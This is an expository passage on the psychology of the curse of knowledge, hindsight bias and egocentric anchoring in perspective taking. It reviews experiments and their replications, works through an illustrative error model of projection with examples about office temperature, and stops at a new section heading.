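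In their review, Ghrear and colleagues describe an experiment in which Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed children and adults blurred images of everyday objects that slowly became clear on a screen. Some participants had to name each object as soon as they could. Others saw the clear picture first, then estimated when a peer of the same age who had not seen it would recognise the object. This second group expected recognition too early. In a later study of people aged 3 to 95, the bias was largest among preschool children and older adults.

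A skill is even harder to set aside than a fact. In *The curse of expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked experts, people of intermediate skill and novices to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. The experts underestimated the time and predicted less accurately than people who knew less. Techniques meant to correct their underestimates helped little. Business guides such as Think Insights now cite the finding as a warning to senior staff, who may mistake their juniors' silence for understanding.

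The experts did not do best, even though they know the task well and may have watched many beginners struggle with it, because they no longer notice steps that a beginner has to work out. People of intermediate skill have less knowledge to set aside and a fresher memory of learning the task. The curse resembles the simulation failures in Heal's drug example, because an expert can imagine being a beginner but only by using an expert's abilities.

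### Hindsight

The curse of knowledge also affects how people judge their own earlier, less informed selves. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal and rated the likelihood of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the outcome gave a British victory 34 per cent on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57. Over several such stories, reading that an outcome had happened raised its rating by an average of 10.8 percentage points. This shift alone is not an error, because an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was. But the shift was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and 8.7 when he asked for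 the answers of students who did not know it, so people were about as poor at judging what they would have thought as at predicting what others thought.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British won gave great weight to the remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, while those who read that the Gurkas won gave it much less. The sentence about Falcon Seaboard may have come to seem important in the same way.

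Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's result have had mixed success. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) closely repeated his second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, also lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The bias seems more dependable in people's memories of their own judgments. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their predictions as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable than they had beforehand. In a 2026 experiment, *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people's memories of their confidence before a task shifted towards their actual performance.

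People can sometimes correct the bias if they have a reason to notice it. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew an outcome first judged its likelihood with hindsight, at 59 per cent on average. When then asked for a foresight judgment, they lowered the figure to 49 per cent, a drop as large as the usual hindsight bias. Unlike Fischhoff's students, who answered only once, these participants answered twice, which may have made it obvious to them that the two answers should differ.

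### The violin and the four containers

Susan Birch and Paul Bloom argued in 2007 that the curse of knowledge affects adults even in a task that most children master by age five. In their story, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, one of four, and leaves the room. While she is gone, her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four, so that a red one is now where the blue one was. Participants gave the percentage chance that Vicki would look first in each container. Vicki should look in the blue one, where she left the violin, though she might return to the same spot out of habit and look in the red one.

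Some participants read that Denise had moved the violin to the red container, and others only that she had moved it to "another container". Vicki did not know about the move, so this difference should not have affected where participants expected her to look. Yet those who knew that the violin was in the red container put the chance that she would look there at 34 per cent, compared with 23 per cent among those who did not know where it was. Participants who knew that it was in a purple container, in a different place, showed no such bias. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge biases adults' predictions only when it points to something the other person might plausibly do.

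Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) hoped to use the task to compare individuals' mindreading abilities. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, they report running it seven times, with 3,074 people in all. Knowing that the violin was in the red container raised that container's rating by about 5 points on average (0.20 standard deviations), compared with 11 points (0.47) in the original. The effect of plausibility, the difference between knowing that the violin was in the red container and knowing that it was in the purple one, fell from 0.65 to 0.24 standard deviations. With only about 50 people in each group, Birch and Bloom had roughly a one in six chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.20.

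Some details also fit the curse of knowledge badly. In one of the seven experiments, the red container was rated at 31 per cent by people who knew that the violin was in the purple one and 29 per cent by people who read nothing about anyone moving the violin. Both ratings were well above the 22 per cent given by people who knew only that it was in another container, yet none of these groups knew anything that pointed to red. Across all seven experiments, knowing that the violin was in the red container did not reliably lower the rating for blue, which is the most direct measure of whether people recognise Vicki's false belief.

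Later results gave Birch and Bloom more support. Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, ran three experiments with a ball and containers of different shapes. Across 1,308 participants, the effect was 0.31 standard deviations, and it did not reliably depend on how different the character was from the participant. In the largest experiment, people who knew where the ball was gave a 40 per cent chance that the character would look there, while people who did not know gave 29 per cent. So adults seem to be biased towards what they know in this task, by between 5 and 12 percentage points, but most still expect the character to act on the false belief.

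The evidence that people misjudge how much others can know or work out is much stronger than the evidence for Birch and Bloom's claim about plausibility. In both the earnings forecasts and the blurred pictures, researchers compared informed predictors with uninformed ones, and they found the bias even though the materials were quite different.

The effect is large in young children. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, gave 230 children aged three to six a version of the false belief task with stick figures. Sally puts her ball in one of four containers and goes home, and Ryan hides it in another. When three-year-olds knew where Ryan had hidden the ball, they had an estimated 26 per cent chance of correctly predicting where Sally would look, about the same as guessing. When they did not know, the chance was 58 per cent, similar to that for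 older children. Children of all ages who failed when they knew the location chose the ball's actual container 80 per cent of the time.

Ghrear and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds understand false beliefs, and usually fail tests of them because they know too much. But removing the knowledge also makes the question easier in another way. A child who doesn't know the ball's current location has only one definite place in mind, the place where Sally put it, and could name that place without thinking about Sally's beliefs.

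### Why knowledge is hard to set aside

Psychologists have two main explanations for the curse of knowledge. One is a failure of inhibition, in which people cannot hold back the answer they know while working out what someone else thinks. This is close to what Goldman calls a failure of quarantine. The other is fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. An answer feels obvious when it is familiar or makes sense of what one already knows, and people mistake this feeling for a sign that the answer is obvious to everyone. Both explain why the error occurs only in people who know the answer, since those who don't have nothing to hold back and no answer feels easy to them.

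The inhibition and fluency accounts differ on which knowledge should bias predictions, and in whom. If the problem is inhibition, any answer that people have to suppress should bias their predictions, whether familiar or strange. The bias should be greatest in people who are poor at holding back responses, such as young children. If the problem is fluency, the bias should depend on how natural the answer feels. A strange answer should have little effect even on someone who knows it well, while familiarity with a subject should be enough to make people overestimate what others know, even if they don't know the answer themselves.

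The large bias among preschool children and older adults fits the inhibition account. An experiment by Peipei Setoh, Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon also fits it. After some practice questions, two-and-a-half-year-olds passed a false-belief task if they did not know where the missing apple was, but tended to point to the apple if they did. Inhibition does not seem to explain everything, though. Bernstein and colleagues found that three- to five-year-olds with more hindsight bias did worse on false-belief tasks, even after controlling for inhibition, age and language.

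The best evidence for fluency comes from experiments in which children learned the answers to factual questions and estimated how many other children would know them. According to Ghrear and colleagues, the children overestimated only when the answers were familiar. A simple inhibition account predicts a bias for both familiar and unfamiliar answers, because the children had learned both. Its defenders could reply that an unfamiliar answer comes to mind less strongly and is easier to hold back. This reply does not apply to tests of people who find a subject familiar but do not know the answer, because they have no answer to suppress. Birch, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues (2017), in *A ‘curse of knowledge’ in the absence of knowledge?*, report that people mistake fluency for a sign that knowledge is common among their peers.

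Birch and Bloom's violin task once seemed to support the fluency account too, because only the plausible location produced a bias. That difference has since shrunk to less than half its original size, so the task now provides much weaker support.

Ghrear and colleagues note in their review that warnings and cash rewards do not remove the curse. This is some evidence against the idea that people could suppress what they know if they tried harder, though they may be unable to suppress it however hard they try. The finding also fits the idea that people misread fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind, because someone who doesn't realise why an answer feels obvious cannot tell how much to correct for it. Ghrear and colleagues expect that several mechanisms work together, and that their relative importance changes with age.

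Fischhoff himself proposed that people absorb an outcome into everything else they know about an event as soon as they hear it. If so, holding back the answer would not be enough. A student who managed to forget that Diamond Shamrock earned $3.66 might still think that the sentence about Falcon Seaboard was the most important in the report.

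## Egocentric anchoring and adjustment

The curse of knowledge shows that people's own answers influence their predictions about others, but it doesn't explain how. One proposal is that people start from their own view and adjust it. This builds on anchoring and adjustment, a mental shortcut that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. For example, few people remember when George Washington was first elected president, but many know that the United States declared independence in 1776, so they use that year as an anchor and guess a somewhat later one. When people predict someone else's thoughts, perceptions or wishes, they use their own as the anchor.

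Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) claimed in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* that people predict another person's view by starting from their own. If they know that the other person's situation is different, they jump some distance from their own view and check whether the new value is plausible, repeating this until a value seems plausible. If they see no reason to expect a difference, they don't adjust. People who do adjust tend to stop too close to their own view, because they approach the plausible values from that side.

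### Where adjustment stops

Suppose Mara rates a horror film at 80 out of 100 and wants to predict her father's rating. From what she knows of him, anything from 30 to 60 is plausible. She starts at 80 and moves down in steps of 5, rejecting 75, 70 and 65 before stopping at 60, the first plausible rating. The middle of her range is 45, so if every rating in the range is equally likely, her guess is 15 points too high on average. Larger steps could take her further into the range. In steps of 15, she would reject 65 and stop at 50.

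Mara could also have reached 60 without taking any steps. If she gave her own rating a weight of *w* and the middle of her range the rest, her guess would be

*w* × 80 + (1 − *w*) × 45,

which equals 60 when *w* is 15/35, or about 0.43. Someone who sees only her final guess cannot tell which method she used. A projection weight describes where a prediction ended up, whatever process produced it.

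The two methods give different answers when Mara's own rating or her range changes. In this table, adjustment moves in small steps and the weight stays at 0.43.

| Mara's rating | Plausible range | Adjustment stops at | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 to 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 30 to 60 | 60 | 69 |
| 80 | 20 to 70 | 70 | 60 |
| 50 | 30 to 60 | 50 | 47 |

If Mara liked the film more, the weighted average would rise, but adjustment would still stop at 60. If she were less sure of her father's taste, adjustment would stop sooner, but the average would not change. So biased predictions alone are not enough to show whether people adjust in steps.

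### Time, money and nodding

Most of the five experiments by Epley and colleagues used messages that could be sincere or sarcastic. In one story, Tom sees a comedian, then leaves a message on his friend Steve's answering machine telling him to see for himself how hilarious the man is. Some participants had read that Tom loved the show, others that he hated it. Steve doesn't know Tom's opinion, so both groups should make the same prediction about how he will take the message.

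Seventy students at the University of Chicago heard 12 such messages. On a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), those who judged what Tom meant gave an average of 0.61 after reading about a bad experience and −0.52 after a good one. Those who predicted the listener's interpretation gave averages of 0.34 and −0.27. They partly allowed for the listener's ignorance, which reduced the gap between the good and bad experiences from 1.13 to 0.61, but it should have fallen to zero. The remaining gap corresponds to a *w* of about 0.54.

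Adjustment takes time, so people in a hurry should stay closer to their own view. Another 96 students judged whether the listener would hear sarcasm, either at their own pace or within three seconds. Hurried students expected the listener to hear sarcasm in 66 per cent of messages after a bad experience and 28 per cent after a good one. For students who took their time, the figures were 50 and 45 per cent, a difference too small to be reliable. The hurried students also took longer to say that the listener would disagree with them (1,013 milliseconds) than to say that the listener would agree (820 milliseconds).

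Offering a reward for accuracy had a similar effect to allowing more time. Sixty-one students at the University of British Columbia tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimated what percentage of uninformed tasters would identify them correctly. In an earlier test, only half of uninformed tasters had done so, which is what guessing would achieve. Students who could win a $50 gift certificate for the best estimate gave an average of 54 per cent, and the others gave 65 per cent.

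This is surprising, because the business students who tried to ignore companies' actual earnings stayed biased even though they were paid for accuracy. The difference in results may come from the tasks. A student who thinks a little harder about two similar colas can work out that about half of all guesses will be right, but students can't work out what other readers made of an earnings report by thinking harder about it.

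These results show that people rely less on their own view when they have time and motivation. They don't show that people adjust away from that view in steps, because someone with more time could also average the two perspectives and give more weight to the listener's ignorance. Epley and colleagues designed their last two experiments to test the process more directly.

One experiment relied on people accepting a statement more readily while nodding than while shaking their heads. Fifty-three students at Cornell University listened to part of a Queen song played backwards. Nearly all those listening for the words "It's fun to smoke marijuana" heard them, and nobody else did. All the students then estimated how many of their peers would hear the words without a hint. Students who had listened for the phrase estimated 55 per cent while nodding and 44 per cent while shaking their heads. The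 others, who presumably started from a low figure and moved up, estimated 16 per cent while nodding and 28 per cent while shaking their heads.

Early stopping can explain this reversal, whereas a general tendency to give higher numbers while nodding cannot. But neither difference was reliable on its own, and the combined pattern only just reached statistical significance.

In the final experiment, 78 Harvard students read ambiguous emails along with background information that suggested either sarcasm or sincerity. Some estimated what percentage of readers would take each email as sincere, while others gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible.

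| Background | Time limit | Average estimate | Average plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed to sarcasm | None | 61% | 59 to 73% |
| Pointed to sincerity | None | 78% | 64 to 78% |
| Pointed to sarcasm | 3 seconds | 44% | 59 to 73% |
| Pointed to sincerity | 3 seconds | 83% | 65 to 78% |

Without a time limit, participants' estimates lay almost exactly at the edge of the range nearest their own interpretation. Epley and colleagues argue that weighted averaging cannot explain this, because any weighting should shift both ends of the range along with the estimate, leaving the estimate near the middle.

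That argument assumes that people form ranges and estimates in the same way, but the results from the hurried students suggest otherwise. The time limit moved one estimate by 16 points and hardly changed the ranges, so Epley and colleagues conclude that people who gave ranges were not adjusting. But if the ranges come from a different process, they can't show where a weighted average should fall. Different students gave the ranges and the estimates, so it is also unclear whether any individual stopped at the edge of their own range. And an estimate of 44 per cent lies well outside the plausible values, although someone who stops at the first plausible value should not end up there. Epley and colleagues suppose that people in a hurry accept values they would otherwise reject. This is reasonable, but it makes the stopping point harder to predict.

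The effect of time has not held up well in general anchoring research. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports four studies with 898 people in which less time did not draw estimates closer to the anchor, and recommends discarding the model in its current form. But the anchors in those studies were more or less random numbers. Epley and colleagues had already argued that numbers supplied by an experimenter bias people differently, by bringing to mind information that fits the number. Only anchors people produce themselves, and know to be wrong, should lead to true adjustment.

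*Ideological Differences in Anchoring and Adjustment During Social Inferences* provides better support. Its two studies examined how much Americans on the left and right think their political allies resemble them. Under time pressure, liberals and conservatives assumed equal similarity. With enough time, liberals assumed less. We would expect this if both groups start from themselves and liberals then adjust further.

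### The director task

Eye movements can show what people consider before they settle on an answer. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, seated two people on opposite sides of an upright grid of 16 slots with objects in some of them. One person, the director, worked for the experimenters and told the participant which objects to move. Covers hid a few of the objects from the director, and the participant could see which ones.

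In one arrangement the participant saw three candles of different sizes, but the smallest was hidden from the director. When the director asked for "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of the two he could see. Yet on average, participants first looked at the hidden object about 0.6 seconds before they first looked at the right one. They also took about 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the right object than in control trials, when the hidden slot held something unrelated, such as a toy monkey. In 23 per cent of the test trials they reached for the hidden object, and in most of these they picked it up and moved it. They never did so in the control trials.

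Because the 20 participants may have lost track of what the director could see, Keysar and colleagues ran the task again with 40 people who hid the objects themselves, in slots that stayed the same throughout. These participants still reached for the hidden object in 20 per cent of the trials.

In a 2004 study, Epley, Carey Morewedge and Keysar gave children and adults a similar task. The two groups were equally quick to look at the hidden object, but adults were quicker to turn to the one the director meant. The researchers concluded that children and adults both start from their own perspective and differ mainly in how well they correct it. The evidence that children correct more slowly is firmer than the evidence that both groups start the same way, since a study can miss a difference that exists.

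These experiments support the idea that people first react egocentrically and then correct themselves. But the hidden candle was the smallest of the three, so it fitted the director's words better than the candle he meant. A listener who considered both the words and the director's view from the start might still look at it first. It is also unclear whether the correction happens in steps, because there are no intermediate points between one candle and another. Epley and colleagues argue that many either-or judgments rest on a question of degree, such as how likely a listener is to detect sarcasm, but this is more plausible for sarcasm than for choosing a candle.

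### Slower answers further from oneself

If people adjust in steps from their own view, predictions further from that view should take longer. In *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences*, Tamir and Mitchell (2013) asked participants in three studies to judge the attitudes of a similar or a dissimilar person and to report their own. Response times rose with the distance between the two answers, but only when the other person was similar. This suggests that people anchor on themselves only when judging people like themselves.

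Later findings make that restriction doubtful. In *Egocentric anchoring-and-adjustment underlies social inferences about known others*, Wang, Simpson and Todd (2023) concluded from eight experiments that people also start from themselves and adjust when making inferences about people they know. The experiments covered people who differed in how similar and familiar they were to the participants. Epley and colleagues had expected the process to matter less for family and close friends, whose views one can often simply recall. In Farrar and Ostojić's ball experiments, adults were about as biased when the character was a dog as when it was a person of their own background.

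Rodríguez Aramendía and Kaplan (2026), in *The emergence of egocentric biases when comparing others*, compared predictions about individuals with predictions about groups. In two experiments, 118 participants rated how likely they were to do everyday things such as eating spicy food or cycling to work. They then rated two invented people and two groups, city dwellers and villagers. Slower ratings of others were again further from participants' ratings of themselves, and this relationship did not differ reliably between individuals and groups. An earlier brain-imaging study, *Social knowledge about others is anchored to self-knowledge in the hippocampal formation*, found the same pattern in a much smaller sample.

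In a second task, participants learned that a stranger was more or less likely to do something than one of the people or groups they had rated. "More" meant halfway between that rating and the top of the ten-point scale, so a 6 became an 8. They then chose which of two other ratings was closer to the stranger's. In the earlier study, the final comparison always involved groups, so people's own preferences might have influenced only comparisons with groups. Rodríguez Aramendía and Kaplan used groups in one experiment and individuals in the other, and found the influence in both.

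Participants did not need their own preferences for this task, yet they chose slightly more accurately when the stranger's rating was further from their own. The researchers estimated that a difference one standard deviation larger would raise accuracy from about 72 to 73 per cent. The size of the difference had no detectable effect on speed, although adjusting further should take longer. Participants may have calculated the stranger's rating instead of adjusting towards it, in which case the task provides little evidence about whether people adjust in steps. The study's main contribution is to show that people's own preferences affect their judgments about groups as well as individuals.

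Slow answers may not be a sign of adjustment, however. Hutcherson (2019), in *Applying the DDM*, points out that people choose both more slowly and less consistently when they are unsure. Suppose someone accepts ice cream 95 per cent of the time and lettuce 55 per cent of the time, whether choosing for themselves or for a friend. Their two choices will differ about 10 per cent of the time for ice cream (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) and about half the time for lettuce (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). Most of the differing choices will therefore be about lettuce, which people decide on more slowly because they are less sure. A researcher would find that differing choices take longer even if nobody had adjusted.

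*A Multi-Attribute Neurocomputational Model Explains Divergent Choices for Self and Others* (2016), by Alison Harris, John Clithero and Hutcherson, tested egocentric anchoring with food choices and a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as the build-up of noisy evidence to a threshold. As in earlier studies, people were slower when they chose differently for someone else. Yet for most participants, a model that used the other person's preferences from the start did better than one that began with the participant's own and switched later, once the second model was penalised for its extra complexity. Brain recordings also showed signals of a food's value at about the same time whether people chose for themselves or for others. In the paper's account, a single mechanism handles both kinds of choice but weights attributes such as taste differently for each.

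Noise could also explain why Tamir and Mitchell found the pattern only for similar people. When two people have similar tastes, most differences between the answers come from uncertainty, and uncertain answers are slow. Real differences in taste are often obvious and quick to judge. The ratings in the 2026 study have the same problem. Rodríguez Aramendía and Kaplan asked participants how confident they were in their self-ratings but left these answers out of their response-time analysis.

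A simple model of food choices may not hold for every kind of prediction, and it doesn't explain why people in the director task reach for a candle that the director can't see. But response times alone are weak evidence for adjustment. According to *Model comparison to dual-process accounts*, an appendix to the food research, psychologists often describe anchoring and adjustment too loosely for anyone to know exactly which model to test.

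### Other ways to reach the same answer

People may instead work out both perspectives at once and then choose between them. They usually choose their own because it is more vivid or more practised, and choosing the other takes effort. Like anchoring and adjustment, this selection account predicts slow answers and egocentric mistakes when the perspectives conflict, but under it the advantage of one's own view is less permanent. Practice with another person's perspective could make it harder to respond from one's own, which should not happen if one's own view is always the starting point.

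In *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*, Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2025) found that students' advantage for their own viewpoint depended on which viewpoint they reported from first. In the first experiment, 34 students searched for a digit on a flat screen and had to take the viewpoint of a figure at the side to tell a 6 from a 9. They then pressed a button to report the digit's location, from their own viewpoint in one block of trials and from the figure's in another. Students who began with their own viewpoint were about 0.2 seconds faster in that block than in the other. Those who began with the figure's viewpoint had no reliable advantage for their own, and they were about half a second slower to report from their own viewpoint than the students who had started with it.

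This fits competition between perspectives better than a fixed egocentric anchor. But the students were locating a digit, not judging what anyone thought, and they had to take the figure's viewpoint at the start of every trial. Samuel and colleagues also describe a computer version of the director task in which people usually responded faster from their own perspective, except right after taking someone else's.

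In 2003 the psychologist Rachel Karniol proposed that people start from a general picture of what others are like, not from themselves, and adjust that picture when they know something distinctive about the person. Mind-space also allows a prediction to start from a mind other than the predictor's own. Epley and colleagues accept that people may rely on stored pictures of others when their own view seems irrelevant, as when a logger predicts what an environmentalist thinks. Opponents in a dispute tend to overestimate how much they disagree, whereas insufficient adjustment would lead them to underestimate it.

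Participants in the sarcasm experiments are less likely to have started from an average person. They predicted the same listener's reaction to the same message, yet their errors depended on what they themselves had read about Tom. It is harder to tell where people start when they predict opinions, because the false consensus effect shows that their idea of the average person is already biased towards their own views.

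Leaf Van Boven and colleagues suggest that people predict someone's emotion by first estimating how they would feel themselves in that person's situation, then adjusting for differences between themselves and that person. The anchor can therefore be an imagined feeling rather than the predictor's current one. A well-fed person predicting how a hungry colleague feels can misjudge how they would feel if hungry, or overlook how the colleague differs from them. Adjusting more for the colleague's personality would not correct the first mistake.

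People can also combine their own case with direct evidence about the other person. In *Cue Sources and Cue Utilization Patterns of Social Mentalizing during Two-Person Interactions* (Dai, Li and Jia, 2023), 48 students played a spot-the-difference game in pairs. Each watched a video of their partner's first ten seconds and predicted how many differences the partner would find in 20 seconds. The predictions rose with both the partner's score so far and the student's own score. Dai and colleagues interpret this as adjustment from oneself, but a weighted average would also fit the results, and a student's own score may have been useful evidence of how hard the pictures were.

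There is fairly good evidence that people often begin with their own view, or at least give it an early advantage. The evidence is much weaker that they then move away from it in steps and stop at the first plausible value, and it comes mostly from the nodding experiment and the comparison of estimates with ranges.

### Taking a perspective and asking for it

Telling people to take another person's perspective is an obvious remedy if they stop adjusting too soon, but it does not consistently make them more accurate. *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), by Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Epley, reports 25 experiments in which participants tried to read emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, detect lies, or predict their spouse's preferences, with or without this instruction. Most people asked beforehand expected the instruction to help. If anything, it slightly lowered accuracy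 overall, and it sometimes made people more confident.

The instruction did reduce egocentric bias, but what people put in place of their own view was no more accurate. In the last experiment, people predicted the other person's views better after learning them in conversation, but not after only imagining them. Wundrack, Prager and colleagues note in *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* (2018) that moving away from one's own view is not enough, because one has to replace it with what one knows about the other person.

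This also explains why time and money could help in the earlier experiments. Students who judged the colas or the answering-machine messages knew that the other person had not seen the labels or heard about Tom's evening, and only had to make full use of that knowledge to correct themselves. Someone trying to read a stranger's face may have no such information.

Mara is in the same position with her father. If her range of 30 to 60 is sound, moving from its edge to its middle will improve her guesses on average. But if the range comes from a stereotype about older people, and her father loves horror films and would give this one 85, every step down from her own rating of 80 makes her prediction worse. Imagining his reaction more vividly won't reveal the mistake, because she would be relying on the same beliefs about him. She could ask him what he thought of the last horror film he saw. If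 he is honest and knows his own taste, she could learn from his answer that her range was wrong.

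## How a difference between two minds turns into a prediction error

Mara could misjudge her father's film ratings by giving her own taste too much weight, or by having the wrong idea of what people like him enjoy. A small model can separate these two mistakes. The model is an illustration made for this reference, and nobody has fitted it to data.

### How much one's own case should count

Nadia wants to guess what office temperature a colleague prefers. Preferences in their company average 21 °C, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual distance from the average) of 2 °C. Nadia prefers 23 °C, one standard deviation above average.

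Let *x* be the predictor's deviation from the average and *y* the target's, both in standard deviations, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation, *c*, is the actual similarity. The predictor expects the target to deviate by *wx*, where *w* is the projection weight. If *w* is 0.5, Nadia expects her colleague to be half as far above average as she is, and guesses 22.

The mean squared error is the average of the squared misses over many such pairs:

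E[(*y* − *wx*)²] = E[*y*²] − 2*w* E[*xy*] + *w*² E[*x*²] = 1 − 2*wc* + *w*².

A predictor who ignores their own case and always guesses the average has a *w* of 0 and an error of 1. Projection beats this only if *w*² is smaller than 2*wc*, which means that *w* must be below 2*c*. To find the best weight, one can rewrite the error as

(1 − *c*²) + (*w* − *c*)².

The predictor can't change the first term. The second is the cost of a wrong weight, and it disappears when *w* = *c*.

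| Actual similarity (*c*) | Error with *w* = 0.5 | Error with the best weight | Error when ignoring oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A weight of 0.5 is close to the 0.54 that the answering-machine experiment implied. If Nadia uses it for her sister, and *c* is 0.6, her predictions are almost as accurate as this method allows. If she uses the same weight for a stranger in the company, and *c* is 0, her typical miss rises from 1.6 °C to 2.2 °C, and she would do better to ignore her own preference.

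Even for two people in the same company, *c* can be 0, because once Nadia knows the company average, her own deviation from it gives her no information about a randomly chosen colleague's. A positive *c* requires some further link, such as family or friendship. The Bayesian defence of projection applies instead when people don't know the average and use their own position as a clue to it.

### The wrong average

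Nadia now has to set the thermostat in a retirement home, where residents prefer 23 °C on average. She still assumes an average of 21. The centre shift *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages, is one standard deviation. A resident's distance from the average Nadia has in mind is therefore *d* + *y*, and the error becomes

E[(*d* + *y* − *wx*)²] = *d*² + 1 − 2*wc* + *w*².

The centre shift adds *d*², here 1.00, to the error whatever the weight. Even if *c* were 0.6 and Nadia chose the best weight, her error would be 1.64. Ignoring her own preference would not help, because she would then guess 21, the average of her own group, and so project her colleagues' preferences instead of her own.

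When many people make predictions, errors from a wrong weight partly cancel, because those who like warm rooms guess too high and those who like cool rooms guess too low. Errors from a wrong average remain, because everyone who shares the assumption misses in the same direction. If Nadia asked the whole office what the residents would like, the average answer would still be about 21, and the agreement might make her more confident.

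Realising that the groups differ is not enough either, because people can overestimate the difference. If Nadia supposed that residents prefer 26 °C, her estimate would be 1.5 standard deviations too high, adding 2.25 to her error, more than if she had noticed no difference. Payne, Bird and Catmur (2025), in *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness*, cite the example of Republicans who overestimated how extreme Democrats' views were on taxes, abortion, gay rights and racial policy.

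### Locating a mind

Two people can be alike in some ways and not in others, which a single number for similarity can't show. Nadia may share a colleague's optimism but have a much better memory. Mind-space captures this by giving each mind a position on many dimensions. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* (Conway, Catmur and Bird, 2019) based the framework on face research, which describes each face by its position on dimensions such as jaw width, with the average face at the centre. The dimensions of mind-space can be personality traits, abilities such as working memory, or anything else that distinguishes one mind from another. They can also be correlated. Someone who believes that suspicious people tend to be aggressive will adjust their estimate of both traits in a person after learning about one.

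To predict what someone is thinking, people first estimate what that person is like from a sample of their behaviour. In an example from *Anti‐social learning*, someone who sees a person offer to help a stranger may represent that person as kind, and then infer that they believe helping others is good for society. The predictor combines this estimate with the person's situation, giving more weight to whichever allows the more precise prediction, so personality hardly matters when a bear is chasing someone.

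Conway and colleagues illustrate this with a false-belief task in which Anne moves Sally's ball from a basket to a box. People who know nothing about Sally assume that she is about as suspicious as the average person, and expect her to look in the basket. If they know that she is very suspicious, they may expect her to think that Anne has taken the ball, and to check the box first. A predictor who grew up among untrustworthy people may expect the same without knowing anything about Sally. This is another case of a wrong average, because the predictor overestimates how suspicious the average person is.

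In this account, people who use mind-space place a stranger at its centre rather than modelling the stranger on themselves. But they know far more about their own thoughts in various situations than about anyone else's, so their predictions should be best for minds near their own position. People near the centre can use their own minds as a model for most strangers, but those far from it have detailed knowledge of a kind of mind that few others have.

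The error model shows how much this can matter. If deviations follow a normal distribution, the error for a predictor at distance *x* from the average is

(1 − *c*²) + (*w* − *c*)²*x*².

When *w* is 0.5 and *c* is 0, the error is 1.00 for an average predictor, 1.25 for one a standard deviation from the average, and 3.25 for one three standard deviations away. The students in Krueger and Clement's study who gave unusual answers fit this pattern.

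Unusual predictors can avoid the extra error by putting less weight on their own mind, but only if they know they are unusual. Conway and colleagues therefore give self-knowledge an important role. People who wrongly believe they are average will treat their own mind as a good model for strangers.

An average predictor who faces an unusual target gains nothing by giving less weight to their own position, because that position is already the average. They have to find out how the target differs from it. Conway and colleagues cite studies in which non-autistic people were worse at recognising the emotions and mental states of autistic people than those of other non-autistic people. In *The theory of mind hypothesis of autism*, Long, Catmur and Bird (2025) apply mind-space to autism and reject the claim that autistic people simply lack a theory of mind. If misunderstanding depends on the distance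 between two minds, a failure to understand someone is weak evidence of a general deficit in either person.

### A dimension the predictor does not have

A swimming coach tells a new pupil to picture the perfect stroke before each length, and the pupil doesn't improve. The pupil is one of those people who form no mental pictures at all. The coach has vivid mental images and has never heard of anyone without them, so the coach's model of how minds can differ doesn't include imagery.

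The coach can explain the failure only by using the dimensions of their own mind-space. They might decide that the pupil is less motivated than most and give a pep talk, or that the pupil is inattentive and repeat the instruction more slowly. Each explanation moves the pupil to a new position in that space, but no position there corresponds to a lack of mental imagery. More careful adjustment may even make matters worse by leaving the coach with false beliefs about the pupil's motivation.

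Suppose a share *m* of the variation between targets comes from the missing dimension, and this dimension is unrelated to everything the predictor represents. Even a predictor who locates every target perfectly on all the other dimensions will then have an error of at least *m*. If the missing dimension is correlated with one the predictor represents, adjusting along that one will remove some of this error, but not all of it unless the correlation is perfect.

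More evidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Mental inference*, Burger and Jara-Ettinger treat people as using Bayesian inference over a set of possible models to work out what kind of mind an agent has. This inference only shifts probability between models already in the set. If none of the coach's models allows for a mind without imagery, further lessons will only make the coach more certain of whichever wrong model fits best.

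Conway and colleagues think that people learn the dimensions of mind-space from the minds they meet. If so, people are unlikely to learn a dimension on which everyone around them is alike, and they can predict those around them well without it. Not having learned it leads to prediction errors only when they meet someone from outside that group.

A wrong average is easier to correct than a missing idea. After a few complaints, Nadia will learn that the residents like warmer rooms, even if she never finds out why. The coach needs a new idea, and could get it by asking the pupil what happens when they try to picture the stroke.

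### Tests with real people

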